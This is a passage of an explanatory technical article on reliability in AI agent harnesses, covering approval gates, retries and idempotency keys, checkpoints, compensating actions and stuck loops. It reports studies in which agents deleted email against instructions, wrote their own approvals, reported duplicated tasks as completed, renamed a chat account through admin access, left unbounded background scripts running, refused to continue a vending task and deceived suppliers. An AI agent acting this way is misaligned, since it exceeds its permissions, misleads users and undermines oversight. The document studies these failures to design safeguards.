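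Salle and colleagues cite an experiment by Lindenbauer and colleagues in which agents solved as many programming tasks with masking as with summarization, and at lower cost. Anthropic recommends clearing large results that the agent can fetch again. But other text still accumulates, so a very long run may need a summary too. Masking also leaves early constraints far from the current step, and ConPACT showed that agents often disregard constraints at that distance.

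### Enforcing approval in code

Pinning and masking keep a rule readable, but the model can still disobey it. In the inbox experiment, agents deleted email in 13 of 100 sessions even though the user had just restated the constraint. In one case, the agent itself wrote something resembling an approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time, and eventually deleted eight emails. A better summary wouldn't have prevented these violations, because the constraint was still in the agent's context.

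The deletion tool in this experiment ran as soon as the agent called it. An *approval gate* in the harness would instead hold the call until the user approved it, and would ignore any approval written by the agent. The researchers didn't test a gate, but one that covered every deletion would have blocked all 13 violations, as well as the 30 that occurred without a reminder.

A gate is still useful despite the 99.7% compliance in the tool test, because it doesn't depend on that rate. The test covered one decision at a time, and small error rates add up over a long cleanup. At a violation rate of 0.3% per decision, the chance of at least one violation in 100 independent decisions is 26%.

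A gate also checks where an approval comes from, which a model can't do reliably from text alone. In one of Chen's tests, a message falsely claimed that the operator had withdrawn a pinned rule, and agents then broke the rule in 17% of trials. Telling them that nothing in the conversation could override the rule reduced the rate only to 10%.

The gate has to cover every way the agent can take the action. Yue's agent deleted email through terminal commands, so a gate on a dedicated deletion tool would not have stopped it. A gate also can't prevent a mistake that the user approves, such as deleting the invoice wrongly labeled a duplicate. Nor can it enforce a preference such as citing primary sources, so pinning is still the better option there. For a request like Yue's, which asked only for suggestions, the harness could give the agent read-only access to the inbox until she had seen the list.

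## Actions carried out twice or only partly undone

An approval gate can ensure that the user agreed to an action, but it doesn't control how many times the action happens. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay the $800 due on `invoice_03.pdf`, enter the payment in the accounts and email a confirmation to the supplier. The user approves the payment and the harness sends it to the bank, but no reply arrives within thirty seconds. The harness records a timeout and sends the payment again.

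The harness can't tell which of three situations caused the timeout. If the first request never reached the bank, the retry is correct. If the bank paid but its reply was lost, or if the request is still in a queue and goes through a minute later, the bank pays twice and the supplier receives $1,600.

The retry would be harmless if payments were *idempotent*, meaning that making one several times had the same effect as making it once. Marking an invoice as paid is idempotent, but transferring $800 isn't.

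### Making a retry safe

An *idempotency key*, an identifier that the sender attaches to the request, can give a payment this property. The bank stores the key with the result. If another request arrives with the same key, the bank returns the stored result without moving any money. As Li proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), the harness can then safely repeat the request until it gets a reply. It keeps trying until at least one copy gets through, and the bank acts on at most one because all copies carry the same key, including any delayed in a queue.

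Keeping the key the same is easy if the harness resends its own stored request. It is harder when the harness passes the error to the model, as many do, and the model writes a new tool call. The first call might carry the note "Invoice 03, July" and the second "July services, invoice 03". Harnesses often compute the key with a hash function, which turns a text into a short code. If the harness hashes the whole request, the two notes produce different keys, so the bank treats the payments as unrelated and makes both.

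Published designs differ in what they include in the key. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) hashes the task, the tool and all the call's arguments. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) combines the agent, the type of action and its full content with a time window. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) uses only selected fields and by default recognizes a repeated key for 24 hours. The last two rows of this table show how much the designer's choice of fields matters.

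| Basis of the key | Retry with a reworded note | Second $800 payment to the supplier that the user does want |
|---|---|---|
| All arguments | New key, so the bank pays twice | Same key if the wording is identical, so the bank pays only once |
| All arguments and a time window | New key, so the bank pays twice | New key once the next window begins |
| Supplier and amount | Same key, so the bank pays once | Same key for 24 hours, so the bank pays only once |
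| Invoice number | Same key, so the bank pays once | New key if the payment is for another invoice |

A time window can also cause a duplicate without any rewording, because a retry sent just after the window ends gets a new key.

An invoice number works well because it identifies the debt however the model words its request. Many actions, such as posting a comment, have no such number. Li suggests that the harness assign one key to each intended action and replace any key that the model supplies on a retry. The harness still has to determine whether a new call is a retry or a new action.

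### Model, harness or tool contract

Li also measured how much the model, the harness and the tool's *contract* each affect duplicates. The contract is what a tool offers its callers, such as support for keys or a way to look up past actions. The test used six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment, and a hidden ledger that recorded every action that took effect. Li attached each fault to a particular request, so every model and harness faced the same faults. The study covered 25,930 runs with nine models, a minimal harness and three production harnesses: GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and OpenAI's Codex CLI.

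The table shows how often agents duplicated an action when they used the minimal harness and most tools didn't accept keys.

| What happened to the request | Six frontier models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| It took effect, but the reply got lost | 0.5% | 18% |
| It took effect, but the service reported an error | 8% | 47% |
| It took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it | 56% | about 70% |
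| The network delivered it twice | 74% | 75% |

The frontier models usually checked whether the action had gone through before repeating it. In the payment example, this would find a payment that had completed but whose reply was lost. The check doesn't help if the payment is still in a queue, because the agent finds nothing and pays again. When the network delivers a request twice, the agent sees an ordinary success message and has no reason to check.

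The model therefore matters most for faults where a lookup can settle the question. For those faults, differences between models accounted for 53% of the explained variation in duplicates, and differences between contracts for 30%. For delayed and doubly delivered requests, the contract accounted for 81% and the model for 8%.

Li gives a short proof that a better model can't fully solve the problem of delayed requests. Suppose an agent always completes the payment within ten minutes. If the bank never received the first request, the agent must send a second one within that time. If the first request is instead stuck for an hour, the agent sees the same timeout and the same empty payment list, so it also sends a second request here, and both go through. The agent can avoid paying twice only by leaving the payment unfinished, asking someone who knows more, or waiting longer than the longest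 possible delay.

Waiting before checking works if the longest possible delay is short and known. When every delayed request took 90 seconds, a harness that waited two minutes before checking got 99% of runs right. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour got only 84% right, and the average run took 50 simulated minutes. When keys were available for every action and attached automatically, 94% of runs were right and the average run took a minute and a half.

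Agents also used keys without being told to. When Li changed the contracts so that every non-idempotent action accepted a key, agents attached one in 98% of runs with a fault, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. In 432 cases, the agent repeated a delayed request with its original key, and none produced a duplicate. In two other cases, the agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both produced duplicates.

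A lookup that misses recent actions can be worse than none. Frontier models duplicated 28% to 31% of non-idempotent actions when they had such a lookup, but only 13% when they had none. In 87% of the cases without a lookup, they asked a human operator. The simulated operator always knew what had happened, which probably makes asking for help look more effective than it would be in practice.

Li's results show that a change to the harness can matter a lot. Adding a layer that silently retried failed requests up to three times cut the share of runs without duplicates or omissions from 72% to 50%. The layer had already sent the second payment by the time the model saw anything. Where several connected services each have such a layer, their retries can multiply. Li nevertheless concludes that the harness barely matters, because the three production harnesses performed almost the same as the minimal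 one, but all of them had the same tools and shared a set of instructions.

A protective layer can also make duplicates more common. In one version, GPT-6 Sol was told that the harness would check before any identical retry. It then asked the operator less often, and its duplicate rate for delayed requests rose from 50% to 71%, because the harness couldn't detect those requests either.

Users can't rely on the agent to tell them about a duplicate. In the main experiment, the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the 1,279 runs that contained one. These results come from tasks that told the agent to do everything exactly once. Without that instruction, the duplicate rate for faults that a lookup could resolve rose from 12% to 22%, mostly because of the weaker models.

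### Actions that stop partway

Some actions change several things, and a fault can occur between the changes. Suppose a tool call pays a supplier and then enters the payment in the accounts, but it stops after the bank has paid and before the entry is made. Repeating the call risks a second payment. An idempotency key on the payment prevents this but doesn't create the missing entry.

Sah and colleagues tested how the timing of a fault affects recovery. They ran every task twice under the same conditions, once with a fault and once without, to separate failures to recover from failures to do the task itself. The table shows how often Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 completed four multi-part tasks despite the fault, counting only tasks they completed without one.

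| What the harness does | Fault before any change | Fault partway through | Fault after the change, reply lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retries blindly | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Retries with a key, where the service accepts one | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Checks first, then retries if needed | 77% | 26% | 75% |

Retrying without checking is fine if nothing has changed yet. When a fault interrupted a task partway, checking before retrying rescued only one of the four tasks, the replacement of a cloud service. The harness found that the new service already existed and switched traffic to it. In the Git task, a lock file left by the interrupted command blocked every further attempt. In a storage task, the lookup didn't show the partial upload, so the harness uploaded the data again. To recover, a harness therefore needs to be able to see the unfinished state and have permission to repair it.

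Across all twelve test tasks, keys raised the rate of recovery from lost replies from 21% to only 33%, because few of the services accepted them. With so few tasks, this difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When the researchers added keys to every service, recovery reached 97% and duplicates disappeared. Most of the remaining failures came from empty or invalid model responses before any tool call.

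### What a restore leaves behind

An agent can also recover by returning to a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the state at one moment. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the agent's context and workspace files each time the model makes a decision. When the agent concludes that it is stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what it has learned. The harness then restores the files and context from that checkpoint and adds the note.

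GPT-5.4 succeeded on 62.2% of 82 engineering tasks when it had to continue from its current state, and on 87.8% when it could return to an earlier checkpoint. In one task, the smaller GPT-5.4 mini overwrote six test files by using a wrong setting. Without checkpoints, it recreated similar files that didn't match the originals. With checkpoints, it recovered the originals and kept the repairs it had already made to the program.

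Restoring only part of the state could be worse than not restoring at all. Success fell to 43.9% when the harness restored the context but not the files. The agent's context then no longer matched the files, so the recovery itself had corrupted the state. Success was 51.2% when the harness restored both but left out the note, probably because the agent was more likely to repeat its mistakes.

These tasks suit the method well because an automatic check told the agent after every submission which requirement it had failed. Ordinary work often provides no such signal. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of command-line tasks, the success rate rose only from 78.7% to 83.1%.

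AgentRewind can reverse changes to workspace files, but not a network request or a call to an outside service. If the agent returns to a checkpoint before the payment, the accounts file and the context no longer include the payment, but the supplier still has the $800. Unless the agent's note mentions the payment, the agent is likely to make it again. A restore can therefore cause a duplicate payment that a careful retry would have avoided. AgentRewind takes the results of actions before the checkpoint from its log instead of repeating them, but this doesn't stop the agent from repeating a payment made after the checkpoint.

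The agent's own records can also survive a restore. Shah and Kathrotia say the harness must remove or mark discarded turns in the session history so that the agent can't reload them, and undo any entries the abandoned attempt added to lasting memory. But the harness has to keep some information, and they recommend recording completed external effects and storing approvals where the agent can't change them. They cite work in which agents that retried or restarted could use a single approval several times. Preventing this required a lasting count of how often each approval had been used, so a harness that reset the count to its earlier value during a restore would let agents reuse approvals again.

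The server's cache is another leftover, and it accounted for the 25 changed decisions mentioned in the first section. In those tests, from Zhang and Yang's *Aborted but Not Forgotten* (2026), three of the seven models never changed their decision, while two changed it in all nine of their cases. Rebuilding the cache from the restored transcript eliminated all 25 changes. Caches that reuse calculations only for text in the current request don't have the problem.

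### Compensating for an action

If a restore can't reverse an external effect, a new action may be able to counteract it. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, developed this idea for database operations that last hours or days. They divide a long operation into steps *T*<sub>1</sub> to *T*<sub>*n*</sub> and give each step except possibly the last a *compensating* step *C*. The system guarantees that it will either complete all the steps or, if it has to give up after step *j*, run the sequence

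*T*<sub>1</sub>, *T*<sub>2</sub>, …, *T*<sub>*j*</sub>, *C*<sub>*j*</sub>, …, *C*<sub>2</sub>, *C*<sub>1</sub>

A compensating step doesn't necessarily return the database to its earlier state. In Garcia-Molina and Salem's airline example, the system cancels a seat by subtracting one from the current number of reservations. If it restored the number from before the booking, it would also erase any changes other customers had made since.

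For the invoice, *T*<sub>1</sub> is the payment, *T*<sub>2</sub> the entry in the accounts and *T*<sub>3</sub> the email. If the email fails permanently and the user wants to cancel everything, *C*<sub>2</sub> reverses the entry and *C*<sub>1</sub> gets the $800 refunded. The bank statement then shows two transfers instead of none, and the money is unavailable until the refund arrives. The refund may also depend on the supplier's cooperation. Li therefore counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it.

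Compensation also requires knowing whether the step took place. If the payment is still in a queue when the harness tries to cancel it, the bank may find nothing to cancel and make the payment afterwards.

Compensation is even weaker for an email. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest following a mistaken letter with a second letter that explains the problem. This can correct what the recipient believes, but it can't undo what they have already done, such as shipping goods because the first message confirmed payment. A correction also can't undo a disclosure. If the agent attaches a customer list to an email to the supplier, the supplier has still seen the names. Replacing a leaked password makes the old one useless, but this remedy isn't available for information such as a medical history.

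Choosing the order of the steps carefully can reduce this problem. A saga's last step needs no compensation if the saga is complete once that step is, because no later step can then fail. It therefore makes sense to send the supplier's confirmation last, after the payment and the entry have succeeded.

Some mistakes never trigger compensation because nothing appears to fail. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, a database paper from 1990, considers operations that appear sound when they complete but later turn out to be mistaken. If the agent pays a forged invoice, for example, the bank, the accounting system and the mail server all report success. A compensating step may recover the money, but only after someone notices the forgery.

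### Holding actions back until the end

Compensation is unnecessary if the harness hasn't carried out the action yet. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats an entire task as one *semantic transaction*. File changes go into a temporary copy that the agent can read and edit, while outgoing actions wait in an *outbox*. Cordon also records which earlier results each change or outgoing action depends on. Before anything takes effect, it checks the changes, outgoing actions and dependencies together against the user's intent, the agent's permissions and a set of rules. It then either applies the changes and releases the outgoing actions, or discards both.

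In the payment example, the harness would hold the transfer and the email while the agent prepared the accounts entry. If the agent couldn't complete the entry, the harness could cancel both before they reached anyone. Holding an email back is the only method described here that can fully reverse the decision to send it.

The researchers tested Cordon on 45 tasks with risks that are hard to see in any single step, such as reading a secret, summarizing it and sending the summary to an outside service. Without protection, the agent broke the rules in all 45. Simplified versions of existing defenses stopped 14 violations in time and detected another five only afterwards, while Cordon stopped all 45. In five scripted failures, Cordon restored local files in a median of about four milliseconds, and the agent passed all 15 checks of whether it could resume its work.

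The researchers built the 45 tasks from five kinds of risk that Cordon's rules address, so the perfect score doesn't show how well Cordon would catch an unforeseen mistake. For example, if the agent has permission to pay an invoice and wrongly believes it is genuine, the final check may find nothing wrong.

Delaying actions also restricts what the agent can do. If the accounts entry must include the bank's confirmation number, the agent can't finish the entry while the payment is still in the outbox. The harness would have to release the payment first and rely on a compensating action if a later step failed.

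After Cordon releases a payment, the bank's reply can still get lost. Cordon gives each outgoing action an idempotency key, and after a crash it resends an action that may have gone out only if it has evidence that the first attempt didn't complete. Otherwise it records the action for audit or compensation. If the bank doesn't accept idempotency keys, someone would then have to check whether the $800 had left the account, and whether the first request could still go through, before paying again.

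## Stuck loops

An agent that needs to know whether a payment went through may check the account every minute for an hour. This can be sensible caution or a stuck loop that only uses up resources.

There are two kinds of stuck loop. In an *unbounded loop*, the code sets no limit on turns, time or money, so the program keeps calling the model for as long as the model requests another tool or some check fails. In a *no-progress loop*, the harness has a limit, but the agent spends its remaining steps on actions that achieve nothing. Engineers can find unbounded loops by reading the code before running it, but they can detect no-progress loops only from the trajectory.

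Repetition alone doesn't prove that an agent is stuck. Suppose an agent starts a software build and asks once a minute whether it has finished. If the build has crashed without updating its status, the agent gets the same answer, "still running", that a healthy build would give. Suppose also that one build in ten hangs, and that half of healthy builds finish within 20 minutes and 99% within 40. If there is no result after 20 minutes, the chance that the build has hung is

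0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 18%

After 40 minutes, the probability that the build has hung is about 92%. The agent's twentieth and fortieth checks look the same in the log, but continuing to wait is reasonable after the twentieth and hard to justify after the fortieth. The agent could find out sooner by checking whether the build's log file is still growing.

### Eighty-one turns of waiting

One run in *TheAgentCompany* (2024), a benchmark that simulates a software company in which language models play the colleagues, contains a no-progress loop. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", wrote to the wrong colleague and then waited for a reply. It could change the name because it was logged into the company chat as an administrator and had access to the user administration page.

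*TheAgentCompany* briefly describes what is probably the same incident. In that version, the agent couldn't find the right person in the chat, so it took what the paper calls a fake shortcut and renamed another user. But Wang and colleagues, who describe the log of 201 events in much more detail, write that the agent renamed the account it was using.

A content filter would not flag any of the agent's messages. An office worker might edit a display name, ask a colleague where the code is kept and mention that no answer has come. A permission check could have blocked the renaming, because the task gave the agent no reason to change the user directory. But it could not have blocked the later messages, because waiting for a colleague is normally allowed.

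Wang and colleagues found two points in the log where evidence of the mistake was visible, but the agent didn't act on it. A limit of 30 turns would have prevented more than two thirds of the agent's 98 actions, but the account would still have had the wrong name, because the agent renamed it before the waiting began.

### Loops without a limit in the code

In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for unbounded loops with static analysis, which examines a program without running it. Their analyzer first records, in a common format, where each program calls a model, runs a tool or adds to stored text, and what determines whether it continues. It then connects these points in a graph and looks for cycles, where the program can return to an earlier point. It keeps the cycles that repeatedly reach an expensive call or make the stored text grow, and checks whether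 a limit applies to each one.

A limit covers a cycle only if it constrains whatever keeps that cycle going. An exit that depends on the model's output is not such a limit, because the model may never produce that output. A turn limit can also apply to the wrong loop. For example, if an agent is limited to ten turns per attempt but an outer loop restarts it whenever an evaluator rejects its answer, the number of attempts has no limit.

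The main example comes from the open-source project bisheng, in a function that sends requests to models from the company Moonshot. The function calls the model again as long as its last response ended with a tool request. When the model requests a web search, the code adds two messages to the history and sends the longer history back. The code's `break` command exits only the inner loop that goes through the requested tools. If the model requests some other tool first, the code adds nothing and sends the same history again, so the model may well make the same request.

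Code like this can work for months. Let *h* be the chance that the model stops requesting tools on any one pass. The chance that the loop runs for more than *n* passes is

(1 − *h*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With *h* at 0.5, the loop exceeds 20 passes about once in a million requests, so ordinary testing would probably never reveal the problem. If an unusual input lowers *h* to 0.01, the loop exceeds 20 passes 82% of the time.

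The cost also grows faster than the number of passes, because each call includes the whole history. If the history starts at *c* tokens and grows by *g* per pass, the model reads a total of

*nc* + *gn*(*n* − 1)/2

tokens. With a starting history of 2,000 tokens and growth of 1,000 per pass, ten passes use 65,000 tokens and a hundred use 5.15 million, about 79 times as many. The model's limit on input length may eventually end such a loop with an error, unless the program treats the error as a reason to try again.

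Hou and colleagues describe two similar cases. A planner in LiteRAG ignores errors from its plan parser and keeps asking the model for another plan. NVIDIA's sample code for a virtual assistant responds to an empty answer by adding "Respond with a real output." to the history and calling the model again, with no limit on attempts.

The search covered 6,549 repositories of Python agent software and produced 340 candidates. GPT-5.5 reduced these to 74, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them by hand, in 47 projects. The other six were false alarms, in which the loop had a limit that was hard to recognize, such as a framework's default of three iterations. The most common confirmed problems were retries without a limit (17), repeated tool calls (16) and conversations between agents with no turn limit (14).

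The 47 projects make up about 0.7% of the repositories, but this figure doesn't measure how often agents run away, because the researchers confirmed the loops by reading code and didn't observe runs that failed to stop. The count of flawed projects is probably too low, since a review of alerts from two other methods found seven more loops. The step using GPT-5.5 was also somewhat unstable, and two repeat runs kept only 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed cases. The researchers deliberately excluded no-progress loops that can't be identified from the code, so they wouldn't have found the "Alex Turner" run.

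### Loops that continue after the agent stops

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, tried to cause loops in OpenClaw agents that had their own chat accounts and could run commands on a server. A researcher first asked an agent called Ash to keep checking for recently changed files until nothing more changed. Ash found one changed file, checked again at growing intervals for about three minutes, and then stopped, which was reasonable behavior for the task.

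The researcher then asked Ash to write the time of its latest check into a file and to monitor that file for signs that it was out of date. Ash started two background scripts with no end condition, one to update the file and one to monitor it, and reported "Setup Complete!" When asked what would happen with ten files, Ash correctly predicted wasted resources and processes that would be hard to stop, but it left both scripts running. A turn limit would not have stopped them, because Ash's own run had ended normally.

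In another test, the researcher told Ash and a second agent, Flux, to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. Each agent finished every turn properly, and its message started the other's next turn, so a limit on either agent's turns per message would not have stopped the loop.

It is less clear whether these two agents were stuck. They were following their instructions, which set no goal or stopping point, and they designed a protocol for coordinating agents. The exchange was also inexpensive, using fewer than 7,000 tokens a day. The better objection is that it continued for more than a week without anyone deciding it was worth the money.

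An agent's decision to stop may not be enough either. In a separate test, Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it had no way to mute incoming messages and kept answering whenever someone wrote to it. Ending such an exchange reliably requires a control in the harness that prevents new messages from starting another turn.

### How vending machine agents derail

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave agents a simulated vending machine business with $500 and a daily fee of $2. The agents had to order products by email, restock the machine and set prices. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages, and every model had runs that derailed.

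The trouble usually began when an agent assumed, on the morning of the expected delivery date in a supplier's email, that the goods had already arrived. Deliveries could come later in the day, and the agent's attempt to restock the machine failed. Checking the inventory again later would have solved the problem, but the agent looked for other explanations.

| Model | What the agent kept doing | What changed between messages |
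|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | Wrote that it would use a tool, without making a valid tool call, for about 1,300 messages | Almost nothing |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Refused to continue after declaring the business closed and reporting the $2 fee to the FBI as a crime | The reasons, which eventually included the laws of physics |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Emailed a supplier every day to demand a refund for goods that had in fact arrived | The deadline, which shrank from 30 days to one second |
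| GPT-4o mini, in a version with no daily fee | Waited for the next day | The date |

The harness prolonged some of these loops. Whenever an agent replied without a tool call, the harness sent the message "Continue on your mission by using your tools." This message didn't indicate to o3-mini that its tool calls were in the wrong format, or to Claude that the business was still open.

Backlund and Petersson doubt that long inputs alone explain the derailments. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sales stopped an average of 51 days after its context reached the 30,000-token limit. Across nine models, when the context filled up correlated only weakly (0.17) with when sales stopped. Nine averages are too few to rule out a connection, but the delivery mistakes are a more direct explanation.

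These results are from early 2025, and the leading models now do much better. Andon Labs' current version, *Vending-Bench 2*, simulates a full year over 3,000 to 6,000 messages. It adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. In the September 2026 results, GPT-6 Astra led with an average final balance of $15,515. The best models used their tools at a steady rate all year, and their performance did not decline. Better models may not be the only reason for the improvement, since the new version also gives agents clearer goals and better tools for notes and reminders.

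Agents still have a lot of room for improvement. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's summary of the benchmark, *Vending-Bench 2*. But loops don't seem to be the main cause of the gap. The misconduct in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) consists largely of agents deceiving suppliers, for example by inventing competing offers, which requires pursuing a goal fairly coherently.

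### Why a new plan often fails

Developers often respond to a loop by telling the agent to make a new plan. This works if the plan was the problem. In many stuck runs, however, the plan follows sensibly from a false belief, and a new plan based on the same belief fails too.

If the "Alex Turner" agent had replanned while it still believed that Alex had received its question, it might have sent a reminder, waited longer or asked when Alex would be back. None of these plans would have included asking Alex the question for the first time. Similarly, a vending agent that is certain its goods have arrived has no reason to wait for them, so it contacts technical support or threatens the supplier.

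Wang and colleagues found that the new plans in the 95 failed runs had the same weakness. Magentic-One's coordinating agent keeps a record of progress and often detected that it was looping, but it still based its new plans on the old belief, so the loop continued.

In one vending run, an agent using Gemini 2.0 Flash escaped such a loop by correcting its belief about a delivery. At message 245 it declared that its business had failed, and for hundreds of messages it did nothing useful. At message 1,081 it noticed that the delivery email was dated after its attempt to restock the machine, and it realized that the goods had arrived after that attempt. The right plan was then obvious, and the agent restocked successfully and made some sales.

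A harness can encourage this by prompting the agent to make a new observation before a new plan. After ten turns without a reply, it could have the agent open the sent message and check the recipient. This takes one or two tool calls and, unlike an instruction to try something else, can produce evidence against the belief. But the agent may read the evidence and ignore it, as agents did in many of the 95 runs.

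### Deciding when to stop

Harnesses can use several rules to detect or end a loop, and each can also interrupt useful work.

| Rule | When it applies | What it can miss | What it can wrongly interrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn limit | After a fixed number of steps | Background scripts, or an outer loop that restarts the agent | A long task that is nearly finished |
| Spending limit | After a fixed cost | Cheap loops, such as waiting | Expensive work that is going well |
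| Repetition detector | When recent steps are too similar | Loops in which the wording or the actions vary | Checks on a slow but healthy build |
| Progress test | When a chosen measure hasn't improved for some time | Activity that improves the measure but not the task | Preparation that has no visible result yet |

Turn and spending limits are the easiest to enforce because the harness doesn't have to interpret what the agent is doing. They are the right protection against unbounded loops, provided they cover the whole cycle. Hou and colleagues recommend a turn limit for every run, limits on the number and duration of retries, and a maximum size for the stored history. They also want agent frameworks to apply default limits, so that safety doesn't depend on each developer remembering to set them.

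A single limit rarely suits every task. According to Andon Labs, a year on Vending-Bench 2 costs about $810 in model fees for GPT-6 Astra and about $104 for GPT-6 Sol. A $500 spending limit would stop Astra, which has the best score, partway through the year, but would let Sol wait in a loop for a long time.

A step limit can even create a loop. In one multi-agent system tested in *TheAgentCompany*, a main agent delegated web browsing to a second agent, which often reached its step limit before finishing. The main agent then revised the plan and delegated the task again, but the browsing agent often lost its progress and failed to resume where it had left off. The limit applied only to individual attempts, so it did not stop the main agent from repeating the cycle.

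Repetition detectors can react sooner. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) detects "meltdowns", in which an agent's behavior turns from coherent but wrong to incoherent looping, by measuring the entropy of its recent tool calls. The standard formula is

*H* = −Σ *p*<sub>*i*</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>*i*</sub>

where *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the share of recent calls that used tool *i*. If the last ten calls all used the same tool, *H* is 0, and if they were split evenly between two tools, it is 1. An agent checking a healthy build and one checking a crashed build both score 0, so a low value is better used as a reason to look more closely than as a reason to stop. A detector based on tool calls would also have nothing to measure in the o3-mini run, where the agent made no valid calls. There, the harness could simply have counted messages without one.

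A progress test matches the definition of a stuck loop most closely, but someone has to choose what to measure. For the vending machine, the harness could track sales and stock. This would expose Claude 3.5 Haiku's daily emails, which changed in wording but led to no sales. For a build, it could track the size of the log file. Progress in research and debugging is harder to measure, because an agent that rules out five wrong explanations has made progress even if the program still doesn't work.

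All these rules involve a compromise between wasted steps and lost successes. If *ρ* is the chance that a run will recover within the next stretch of steps, *V* the value of the completed task and *C* the cost of those steps, continuing is worthwhile when

*ρV* > *C*

A task worth $50 justifies another $2 of model calls if the chance of recovery is above 4%. The Gemini agent took 836 messages to find its mistake, and most stopping rules would have ended the run before then. Stopping may still have been the right decision on average, since Backlund and Petersson found that agents rarely recovered once they had derailed. In *TheAgentCompany*, GPT-4o solved more tasks than Llama 3.1 405B at about half the cost, apparently because it gave up on hopeless tasks sooner, although this explanation rests on an informal reading of the runs.

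The formula leaves out external effects. Each extra step can also send another threatening email or make another payment, and when it can, the harness should stop sooner than it would based on the price of model calls alone.

People also misjudge loops. Shapira and colleagues designed their tests after an owner saw two agents replying to each other, panicked and shut down Flux. It later turned out that a person had been prompting the agents every few messages, so the exchange wasn't an endless loop.

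Wang and colleagues identified repeated steps in 33 of the 95 failed runs and premature termination in 22. They judged that a rule for detecting stalled runs could have helped in 38 of the runs, but they didn't rerun the agents to test this. A stricter rule might prevent some repetition but make premature termination more common.

A harness can reduce this conflict by triggering a new observation at an early warning and ending the run at a later, fixed limit. When it stops the agent, it should report what remains unfinished and which external effects have already occurred. In the "Alex Turner" run, that report would have had to include the renamed account, because stopping the agent would not have changed the name back.

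## Shared state and the spread of errors between agents

The false name that the "Alex Turner" agent left in the company's chat system could also have caused a cascade by misleading other agents. For example, a payroll agent that looked up Alex there might have sent a salary statement to the wrong account, even though its own reasoning was sound.

In a cascade, unlike in error propagation within one run, the mistake reaches another agent or system that keeps its own state and could, in principle, reject what it receives. The harness can check for mistakes at this boundary, but cleanup is harder because restoring the agent that made the mistake doesn't remove the copies that others have stored.

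Mishra (2026), in *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG*, uses "cascading" differently, for errors that pass between the stages of one pipeline, such as looking up documents and then reasoning from them. Mishra explains that these errors are hard to catch because each stage's output follows sensibly from the false statement it received, so a checker that compares each output only with the preceding one finds nothing wrong. The same explanation applies to errors that pass between agents.

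### Overload and false claims

In conventional distributed systems, where programs on many computers call one another, cascading failures often spread through load. Suppose a website calls an order service, which calls a payment service, which queries a database, and each caller makes up to three attempts. If the database stops answering, one customer click produces 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 database queries, because each service goes through all its attempts again whenever its caller retries.

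This multiplication barely shows while the database is healthy. If each call fails independently with probability *f*, the expected number of calls per click is

(1 − *f*<sup>27</sup>) / (1 − *f*)

That is 1.1 calls when 10% of calls fail and 5 when 80% fail, and it approaches 27 as the failure rate nears 100%. Retries therefore add the most load when the database can least handle it, and the overload can bring down other services that use the same database. Letting only one layer retry limits the total to three calls. Idempotency keys would prevent repeated payments but not repeated calls.

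Agents can also overload shared services, but the errors that spread between agents are mostly false claims that one agent sends and another accepts. A single message can pass one on. An overloaded service usually returns errors and recovers once the requests stop, whereas an agent that has accepted a false claim keeps answering normally, and the claim stays in its notes even after the original agent has corrected itself. Spare servers help with overload, but a spare agent that reads the same message may store the same false claim.

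### Two agents edit one plan

Agents can also damage shared state without making a false claim. Suppose an accounts agent and a scheduling agent both edit a payment plan, and each saves the whole document after a change.

| Accounts agent | Scheduling agent | Stored plan afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Reads version 7 | Reads version 7 | Version 7: pay invoices 03 and 05 today |
| Adds "hold invoice 03, amount disputed" and saves | Still working from version 7 | Version 8: includes the hold |
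| Finished | Moves invoice 05 to Friday and saves | Version 9: includes Friday, but no hold |

A payment agent that reads version 9 will pay the disputed invoice. Engineers call this kind of overwrite a *lost update*. The two agents that saved the record did their work correctly, and each one's transcript shows a successful save.

A *version check* prevents the loss. Each agent must state which version it edited, and the store accepts the save only if that version is still the latest. The scheduling agent edited version 7, but the plan is now at version 8, so the store rejects its save. The agent then reads version 8, moves invoice 05 to Friday and saves a version 9 that contains both changes. The store must compare the version numbers and save the text in one indivisible operation, because otherwise two agents could both pass the check before either had saved.

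The check can still fail if the harness resends the old text with the new version number after a refusal. It also does not protect an agent that only reads. A payment agent that read version 7 before the dispute could still pay invoice 03 unless the harness checks the version again just before the payment.

A version check also compares only version numbers. If the accounts agent reads the latest plan and adds "invoice 03 is a duplicate, do not pay", the store accepts the entry whether or not it is true. Other agents then read it in the official plan, where it looks more reliable than it did as one agent's guess.

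Entries in shared state can be wrong in combination even when each one is correct. In an example from *Dittany* (Sun, Shao and colleagues, 2026), agents planning a trip on a $3,000 budget select accommodation for $2,880 and transport for $720. Both records are valid, but the trip is $600 over budget. Dittany derives requirements from the user's request and checks both individual results and combinations against them. When a check fails, it repairs the affected work and keeps the rest. In 9,000 tests, this raised the success rate from 58% to 85% and used about 18% more tokens. It still missed about a fifth of the failures.

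### How a false claim spreads

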